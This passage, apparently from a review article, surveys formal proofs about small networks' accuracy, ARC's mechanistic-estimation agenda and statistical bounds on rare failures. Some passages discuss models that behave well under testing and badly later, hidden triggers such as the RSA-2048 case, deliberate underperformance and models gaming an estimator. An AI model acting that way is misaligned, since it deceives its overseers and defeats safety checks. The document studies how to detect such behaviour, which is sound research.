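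The next shortcut works because the scores in the attention table barely depend on the last number, so one list of 64 scores describes nearly the whole table. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is about 13. The program can compute this main pattern exactly and bound the rest without multiplying out the full table.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also trained 604 more models to test longer inputs (K = 5, 10 and 20) and a larger vocabulary. The table gives average bounds for the shortest and longest inputs, with compute rounded to the nearest power of two.

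| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved, K = 4 | Operations, K = 4 | Accuracy proved, K = 20 | Operations, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.5% (estimated by sampling) | 3.6 × 10^44 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 88.4% | 540 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 56.1% | 17 million |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 48.6% | 17 million |
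| Main attention pattern plus a limit on the leftover | 67.5% | 4 million | 54.7% | 17 million |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the leftover | 31.6% | 2 million | 32.2% | 17 million |

The cubic proof is the most impressive of these. For K = 20, running the model on every input would take about 2^70 times the computation that trained GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The bounds at the bottom of the table are much weaker than they look. A model that always answered 63 would be right 6 per cent of the time for K = 4 and 27 per cent of the time for K = 20, so a bound of 32 per cent for K = 20 shows very little.

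The last two rows also save no computation overall, because the program still has to multiply out the copying table. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with less computation, and they connect this to a gap in their understanding of how its matrices produce the copying.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it still treats as arbitrary. The brute-force proof treats the model as a list of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and some of the sub-cubic proofs leave about 4,000. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a program has to process every number that the explanation doesn't supply.

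Comparing models gives better evidence. When Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to all 151 models, they got tighter bounds for those whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. For one family of strategies, this closeness accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound. So a more faithful account gives a better proof of the same length. Across different strategies, though, the shortest proofs use the most understanding and have the loosest bounds. Any imperfect account leaves out some detail, and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing.

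Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof. The sub-cubic programs need a table that specifies how far below the largest number the others must be. The simplest way to compute that table takes longer than running the model on every input, but proof length includes only storing and checking the table. People also had to interpret the models and write the theorems by hand.

### Structureless error

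The attention table is a product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues remove the main patterns from each one, the remaining entries look like random noise. The proof needs a limit on how much these entries can change the difference between two attention scores. In the closely studied model, the true maximum change is 1.85. This is too small to matter, because each step up in the number raises the score by about 7 on the same scale.

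A program can find the 1.85 by multiplying the four leftover matrices together, but a short proof has to avoid that work. If the program multiplies them only in two pairs and then assumes the worst case, it gets 5.7, which is still usable. If it uses the largest singular value of each of the four matrices, it gets 43. If it assumes the worst case at every multiplication, it gets 97, and then it can't rule out that 37 draws more attention than 50. The Frobenius norm, a still cruder measure of each matrix's size, gives 2,732, which is several times the range of scores from 0 to 63.

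The limits grow because they have to cover the worst case, in which none of the noise cancels, although most of it usually does. Suppose we multiply four matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, and the three dimensions they share each have size 32. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms of +1 or −1. This sum is typically about 181 in size, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for 32,768, and each further multiplication widens the gap.

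This is a problem for proof in particular. Someone who only wants a good estimate can assume that the signs cancel as random signs would. A proof can't assume this, because other weights of the same size could make the errors add up. It has to show that these particular weights don't, and the only sure way Gross and colleagues know to do that is to multiply everything out. They suspect there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If so, even someone with a perfect account of a network's algorithm would have to check its noise by brute computation.

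The leftover entries aren't quite random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random ones of the same distribution, the maximum averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true maximum is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the leftover entries have some pattern that nobody has described. An estimate that assumed randomness would have been more than a quarter too low, though still far closer than the bounds from any of the proofs that take little compute.

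Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, went further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, calling provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

### Modular addition

The Max-of-K models have no MLP, but most of the weights in a large language model are in its MLPs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with an MLP. Its task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent each number as a point on a circle, but they could describe what the MLP did only by running it on every input.

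Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency the model has learned, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve, and its weights set the rectangle's position and width.

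This account gives a limit on the error that takes little computation to find. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the possible error of each rectangle depends only on its position and width. A program can add up these errors in one pass over the neurons, without running the network on any of the 3,481 inputs. In the main model, this proves that the approximation is off by at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the true errors are 3 to 5 per cent.

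Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had the expected match between its input and output frequencies. Those 100 models use 358 frequencies, and for 82 per cent of these the true errors were below 10 per cent. The median proved limit for that group was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive bound. So the integral is informative about the MLP, but a limit of 40 per cent on its error doesn't prove that the model adds correctly. The limit is loose because the errors of neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this.

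### Group operations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of how such networks work. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. One earlier team had explained these kinds of networks through "cosets", blocks of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account, in which the neurons together form a symmetric pattern.

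Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. In that network, the logit of an answer depends only on how the answer differs from the correct one. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so a single run is enough to find the margin. The program then computes a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. The bound holds even if the explanation is false, because the program measures how far the idealised network is from the real weights.

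Across 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The gain is small but grows with the size of the group. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but proved nothing for about half. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0 per cent every time.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without good bounds, they found that many departed from the new explanation in one of two ways. In the 55 networks with neither departure, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. A common alternative test, in which researchers alter parts of a network and watch the output, is worse at telling right explanations from wrong ones. It gave results in the direction that the coset explanation predicts even on a network where that explanation can't hold.

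However, a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains real observations, and that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic. A tight bound is much harder to dismiss. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any causal account of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it, for accuracy and simplicity.

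### Work since 2024

These results date from 2024 and concern tiny networks trained on tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical description. People worked out every proof by hand. Slides from a 2024 talk at the Topos Institute list what it would take to go further: ways to handle the noise, stop the required computation from growing exponentially with the number of layers, and automate both the interpretation and the proofs.

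Later work covers more parts of a real transformer. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a fixed piece of text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that no added text up to a certain length changes the output. They tested it on a single-layer transformer with attention, an MLP and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the Max-of-K models lack. The property they prove is much narrower than accuracy.

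*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof about a model's performance, so that nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the intermediate values in all of the model's layers as combinations of a limited set of "features". The recipe bounds the error layer by layer. The error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the most that the layer can stretch any difference, plus whatever the features miss in that layer. If each of four layers could stretch differences tenfold, an initial error of 0.01 would add 100 to the final bound.

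The test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. The recipe gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty comes from features that act on the same neuron. If two features contribute 3 and −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but handling them separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3, and the proof has to allow for the difference. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that pushes each neuron to depend mainly on one feature at a time. The largest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's values almost as well as before. In one layer, a crosscoder trained with a stronger penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance when only the largest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10 per cent for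 a standard one.

Better features would also have to describe the later layers. Using all its features, the crosscoder recovered more than 90 per cent of the first MLP layer's contribution to the model's performance, but only 13 per cent of the last layer's.

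## The case for deductive estimates without proof

The leftover noise in Gross and colleagues' attention table mostly cancelled out, but no short proof could rely on that. In response, ARC's researchers have stopped asking for proof and want to use a network's weights to deduce a number, such as its average output or its chance of doing harm. They accept that the number may be wrong as long as it is usually close, and they call it a mechanistic estimate.

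The obvious alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works well for common events but badly for rare ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example where analysis could do far better. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10^−18. Seeing one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

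This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true chance is 10^−6, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore needs a way to decide when it can assume independence, and to correct the estimate when it can't.

### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the starting rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If you know of no connection between two quantities, you estimate as if they were independent, and you revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

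The toy network shows both steps. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard Gaussians, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x1 − x2 has variance 2, and each hidden unit has mean 0.564. The mean of y is the sum of the two hidden units' means, 1.128. This is exact because means add whether or not the units are related.

Variances add only if the units are uncorrelated. Each unit has variance 0.682, so if we presume the units are independent, y has variance 1.363. But the two units are never active together, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.564², or −0.318. Adding twice the covariance gives the exact variance of y, 0.727. The first answer would have been a mistake in a proof, but it was a reasonable estimate, and we needed only one observation about the network to correct it.

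Number theorists have long reasoned this way about primes. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 2.6 million pairs of primes two apart below one billion. They aren't independent. If n is odd, for example, so is n + 2. Allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and every other prime raises the estimate to 3.425 million, close to the true count of 3.4245 million.

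ARC also needs some assurance that there is a connection to find when the presumption fails. It relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026 by ARC's Mike Winer, gives the example of a reversible circuit, which shuffles all possible strings of N bits. If a randomly built circuit acts like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every string where it was is 1 in (2^N)!, or about 1 in 10^2640 for ten bits. Someone who finds a circuit that does this should therefore look for a pattern, such as a second half that undoes the first.

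ARC applies the same reasoning to neural networks. It believes, but has not proved, that if a network's average output is far from what a good estimator for random networks predicts, something in the network's weights must explain the difference.

### What counts as deduction

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that the cases you haven't checked resemble the ones you have.

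In Winer's example, each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 100 numbers, and 60 score +1 and 40 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator still treats each unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so it returns 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, implies that such averages approach zero almost as fast as averages of coin tosses.

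The rule can also give very inaccurate estimates. ARC considers a network with n-bit inputs, where a crude argument estimates that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n. If the network always outputs 1, sampling is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong. ARC replies that there is some short explanation for why such a network always outputs 1, and that the estimator should receive this explanation along with the weights.

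ARC accepts such a restrictive rule because it worries about a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it and badly later. Any method that generalises from the tests will be wrong about that model. The rule also forbids generalising from tests of parts of the network, since a part could behave differently on inputs that nobody has tried.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a concrete standard. Suppose one run of a network takes time T, and its output has variance V. Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes time T/ε² and has an expected squared error of ε²V. For the toy network with Gaussian inputs, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.0085 in the mean of y.

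The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least this well. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation at most about as long as the weights, such that for every ε:

- the estimator's running time is at most proportional to T/ε²;
- its squared error is at most ε²V;
- it is mechanistic.

As written, this requirement is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just contain the answer, such as the number 1.128 for the toy network. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into a context c and a random part x. The estimator must estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error only has to be small on average over contexts.

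In the toy network, let x1 be the context. The average of y is 0.798 when x1 is 0 and 2.017 when x1 is 2. The explanation "y = |x1 − x2|" lets us work out the average for any x1, whereas a list would need an entry for each value. A 100-bit context has 2^100 possible values, far too many for an explanation the size of the network to list an average for each.

Part of the case for the principle is ARC's argument that when an estimate is wrong by too much to be chance, the error has a cause that an explanation can describe. Suppose a crude argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent, a gap that about 10,000 samples would reveal. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would identify the ten bits, and the estimator would run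 the circuit on every combination. If it had time for only 512, it would count those and assume that half of the rest give 1, which is slightly better than sampling.

The conjecture is only that deductive estimates can match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation shorter than running it. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit, but that is a further conjecture.

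An explanation is also of little use if nobody can find it. In its "train and explain" version, ARC proposes that every training program has a matching explaining program that takes at most about as long to run. The explaining program receives the same random choices and builds up the explanation as the network trains. Producing both the network and its explanation would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone. The explanation could be as large as the network and would not need to be human-readable.

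The finished weights may not be enough to find a deductive estimate. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. Someone who watched the scrambling would still know the original program. ARC hopes that watching a network train will help in the same way.

The estimator uses its explanation without checking it. ARC defends this with the case of a training program that tries many random networks and keeps an exceptionally unlucky one. The explaining program can detect this but has no short way to prove it. However, a mechanistic estimate based on a false explanation can be wrong with no warning to the user, whereas the bounds for group-operation networks in the previous section hold even if the explanation behind them is false. The conjecture also guarantees accuracy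 only on average over training runs, not for the particular network a company is about to release.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has proved a result of this kind for random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with n inputs, n outputs, a fixed number of hidden layers of width n, and no biases. They draw one set of weights at random and, for those weights, estimate the average of each output over standard Gaussian inputs.

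Cumulant propagation summarises a probability distribution by its cumulants and carries them through the network, much as bound propagation carries a range. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and dependence among three quantities at once. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian.

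The toy network shows why cumulants beyond the mean and variance matter. With Gaussian inputs, y exceeds 3 with probability 3.4 per cent. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as y (1.128 and 0.727) gives 1.4 per cent. The standard correction for the third cumulant, which accounts for y's long upper tail, raises the estimate to 3.7 per cent.

The algorithm first chooses a maximum order K, and then works forward through the network:

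1. It starts from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix, it combines the cumulants by an exact rule for weighted sums. In the toy network, the inputs to the two hidden units each get variance 2, and their covariance is −2.
3. At each activation function, it replaces the function with a polynomial that fits well where the unit's input is likely to fall. A formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs as a long sum, which the algorithm cuts short.
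4. After the last matrix, it returns the means.

The error comes from the third step. For the toy network's two hidden units, the first term of the sum gives a covariance of −0.5. Adding the second term brings it to −0.341, and the next nonzero term brings it to −0.328, compared with the true value of −0.318. The sum converges slowly because the two inputs are completely dependent on each other. In a wide random network, different units are only weakly correlated. At width 256, the inputs to two first-layer units typically have a covariance with a magnitude of about 0.125, and variances of about 2. The first term alone is correct to about 2 per cent, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

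This doesn't help with variances, because every unit depends completely on itself. Cutting the sum short there leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants that include the same unit more than once, by also approximating powers of the activation function. For odd K, they track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed these two adjustments as a test, the error stopped shrinking with width.

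### The two theorems

Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the squared error to about 1/n^K. The table of K-th order cumulants has n^K entries, and passing it through a weight matrix takes about n^(K+1) operations. Sampling needs about n^K runs of n² operations each to reach the same error, or about n^(K+2) operations in total. For K of 3 or more, a compressed form of the table saves another factor of n.

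Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about this for networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. Both theorems bound the squared error, averaged over the random weights, as n grows.

- The basic algorithm achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The target ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
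- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², the compressed version takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

The theorems guarantee a smaller saving than the count by order suggests, because the algorithm has to use the next order up when a target falls between two orders. The saving is still large. With n = 256 and ε² = 1/65,536, n²/ε² is about 4.3 billion and n/ε² is about 17 million. These figures ignore constant factors, which grow with depth and may be large, so the theorems guarantee nothing at any particular width. They also don't cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend them to it.

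### Results on untrained networks

Wu and colleagues experimented on ReLU networks of practical widths. For each set of networks, they ran about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages, then compared methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the best algorithms beat sampling on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They did so at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor is around 1,000. A refined form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten. The paper acknowledges that the new method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

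The advantage grows for rare events, which ARC cares about most. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent. In 99 cases out of 100, such an event never occurs in 5,695 sampled runs, so sampling gives an estimate of zero. In the remaining case, the estimate is about 100 times too high.

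Depth is the algorithm's main weakness. With eight hidden layers at width 256, it does worse than sampling once K reaches 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, ignoring constants, raising K by one divides the squared error by 64 with four layers but only by 8 with 32. Raising K by one also usually takes about 256 times as much computation, which sampling could use to divide its squared error by 256.

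An open contest, in which contestants could use any method, including sampling, has since tested this. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that ARC's methods break down as depth grows and that ARC is very confident someone can improve them. In the warm-up round, with eight hidden layers, the leading entries appear to have combined cumulant propagation with small trained networks. Phase 1 had 32 layers at width 256 and $50,000 in prizes, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers switched to 16 layers at width 1,024 to give cumulant methods a better chance. So even for random networks, deduction clearly beats sampling only when the network is wide and fairly shallow.

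### Trained networks

All these networks are untrained. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if an estimator works on the random network, and a program can update it after every training step, it will also work on the trained network. ARC expects the updating to be much harder and has not yet found a way to do it.

Cumulant propagation fails on trained networks because training can create dependence that low-order cumulants don't capture. For example, if an eleventh sign is the product of ten random signs, each +1 or −1, then any ten of the eleven are independent. An algorithm that tracks dependence among at most ten different quantities would therefore estimate the average product of all eleven as 0, but the product is always 1. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such an arrangement in a wide network, but training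 could produce one if it lowers the loss.

In November 2025, ARC described partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC approximates the value that enters the final activation by a polynomial in the inputs, because it doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case. The explanation supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes a program could learn alongside training. The mean, variance and higher cumulants are then infinite sums built from the coefficients. The estimator has time to add up enough terms by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For a layer that is large but not enormous, it needs a shortcut, which ARC was still looking for.

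Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and feeding it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. The plan is at least easier to state now. According to a later reply on ARC's behalf to the critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC had no clear view in 2025 but now imagines a series of estimators, one for each compute budget. These should need no explanation for a random network, but for a structured one they would use an explanation that describes the structure.

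Trained transformers have already provided one test of rare-event estimates, and deduction didn't win it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took small language models with one to four layers and estimated how often each would output a particular unlikely token on random inputs. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, draws such inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and scales the count back down. If the search makes them 1,000 times more common, each hit counts as one thousandth.
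- Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's later methods, fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and reads the chance of the rare token off its tail.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other method, though both beat ordinary sampling. Hilton said in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that ARC has since moved to simpler networks with random weights.

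But importance sampling only works if the search can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* describes a model that acts catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No search will produce that input, but someone who understood the weights might notice that the model is checking for it. Wu and Hilton's models had no such trigger, so their result doesn't settle which approach would work better against one that was deliberately hidden.

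A language model's inputs are another difficulty, because cumulant propagation starts from a distribution with a known formula, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer would accept sampling for this part because nothing has optimised the world's data to look good, whereas training has optimised the model to do so, possibly to the point of deceiving its testers. An estimator could therefore learn the input distribution from examples and use deduction only for the model. ARC has spent little time working out how to do this.

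### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that the plan rests on two bets.

The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a model with trillions of parameters. Christiano thinks this is very likely true. The evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a clean computational experiment. This is real evidence, but mathematicians choose what to work on and may favour phenomena that look explicable.

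The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and Christiano hopes it can also find the explanations, though he thinks this bet has a less than even chance of being right. The train-and-explain version depends on it, and success on random networks is little evidence for it, because a random network needs no explanation.

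Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

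Some replies questioned whether the plan could work at all. One commenter said it sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer was that the plan might well fail, but that it has little to do with P = NP. That seems right, because the second bet is about how much computation it takes to find an explanation relative to the training run that produced the behaviour, which may have used an enormous amount, and doesn't require that explanations be easy to find in general.

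Another commenter asked what it would mean to explain a chess program if no person can read the explanation. Someone replied on ARC's behalf that the explanation should let an estimator predict how often the program beats another from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, its estimated chance of winning there should fall, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program win elsewhere. But the estimator would never report that the program isn't trying to win. According to the same discussion, ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to this standard.

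A third asked why a model that learns to game its tests wouldn't also learn to game the estimator, since ARC wants to train models against these estimates. The reply was that a model can behave in training exactly as a well-behaved model would, and any score based on that behaviour would then be the same for both. A mechanistic estimate also depends on how the model computes its outputs, so it could differ between them. The estimator therefore uses more information than any test does, but a model might still learn to fool it. ARC's researchers say they would have to check any such method against a model that is trying to score well for its own reasons.

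## The case for bounds from samples and training data

ARC aims to outperform sampling, but sampling has a proven limit on its error, which mechanistic estimates of trained networks lack. Statisticians can run a network on random inputs and prove a bound on how often it fails, without looking inside it. The proof depends only on how they drew the inputs, so it is as short for a model with a trillion weights as for the toy network.

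### Exact bounds from test runs

Suppose engineers run a model on 10,000 independently drawn inputs and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 5.3 in 10,000, the chance of this would be (1 − 0.00053)^10,000, or about 0.5 per cent. The chance would be lower if the failure rate were higher.

Clopper and Pearson turned this reasoning into an exact confidence interval in 1934. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability α/2. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur with probability α/2. If n runs produce no failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). At 99 per cent confidence, 10,000 runs without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 5.3 in 10,000. One failure would raise that limit to about 7.4 in 10,000.

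According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the method's interval contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, and is often wider than it needs to be. But when a model has passed every test, the usual textbook formula, which approximates the error by a bell curve, gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the tests had proved that the model never fails.

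Ruling out rare failures takes many test runs. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, engineers need about 5.3 million runs without a failure, and for one in a billion they need 5.3 billion. ARC hopes to deduce such probabilities from the weights largely because testing requires so many runs.

### A certain lower bound for one prompt

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a sample of answers to such a request often contains no harmful ones. The sample then gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues obtain a positive lower bound from the tree of possible answers to a fixed prompt.

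Their method requires that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Suppose a partial answer with probability 0.0004 is already harmful. All its continuations are harmful too, so together they contribute 0.0004 to the probability of harm. If the program finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0001, it can add the two probabilities, because no answer lies on both branches. The probability of harm is then at least 0.0005, and higher if the program missed any harmful branches. This bound needs no confidence level, because the program reads the probabilities from the model rather than estimating them from a sample.

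The tree is far too large to search in full, so the program uses the model's internal values to favour branches that look likely to turn harmful. If it searches in the wrong places, the bound will be too low to be useful, but it will still be true.

Nazeri and colleagues compared this method with plain sampling and with Clopper–Pearson intervals at 95 per cent confidence. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. The table gives results for four prompts at temperature 1.0, where a model samples from its unaltered probabilities.

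| Prompt asks about | Model | Share of harmful samples | Certain lower bound | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosive, for authorised use | Phi-4 | 0 | 3 × 10^−14 | 0.28 |
| An explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 4 × 10^−7 | 0.052 |
| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 4 × 10^−8 | 0.092 |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 2 × 10^−8 | 0.12 |

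Sampling found no harmful answers in these four experiments at any temperature. The highest lower bound was 1.3 × 10^−6, for the bank robbery prompt at temperature 0.4. The comparison puts sampling at a slight disadvantage, since the upper limits imply that 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen full answers from Phi-4. Still, no practical number of samples would have revealed a probability of 10^−14. In one case the search found an opening token that the model rarely picks but that leads to harmful answers when chosen.

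For the first three prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three forbidden terms. The bounds therefore include answers that mention a term while refusing to help.

A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. If a standard allowed one harmful answer in ten million, the second row would show that Llama 3.2 3B fails it. But Phi-4's tiny lower bound is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. The true probability could be anywhere from 3 × 10^−14 to 0.28. The tree also gives a guaranteed upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the finished answers that the judge has cleared. To bring that down to one in a million, the program would have to find harmless answers that together have 99.9999 per cent of the probability, and each long answer has very little.

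Developers can train the model on the harmful answers that the search finds. This changes the model, so the old bound no longer applies to it.

### When the data also chose the model

Clopper–Pearson intervals assume that the model was fixed before the sample was drawn. This assumption fails if engineers test 1,000 models on one sample and keep the one with the fewest errors. Each model has a small chance of looking better than it is, so some of the 1,000 probably will. Training makes the same kind of choice among a vast number of possible weights, so a network's low error on its training data does not by itself show that its error on new data will be low. Generalization bounds correct for this choice.

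The correction works by dividing up the permitted risk of a false bound, δ, among all possible models in advance. A model that takes L bits to describe gets a share of δ · 2^(−L). If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true average loss exceeds the average on n independent examples by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²/Δ²). Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

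R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

- R(h) is the average loss of model h on new data from the same source.
- R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples.
- Δ is the width of the range of possible losses, which is 1 for an error rate.
- L(h) is the length of the model's description in bits, in a code chosen before anyone saw the data.

The toy network takes 96 bits to describe, 16 for each of its six weights. If someone had trained it on 10,000 examples, then at 99 per cent confidence its true error rate would be at most 6 percentage points above its training error. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, and the same formula gives a limit of 2,350 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call a bound like this vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The bound is informative only if the description is shorter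 than about 2.9 bits per training example.

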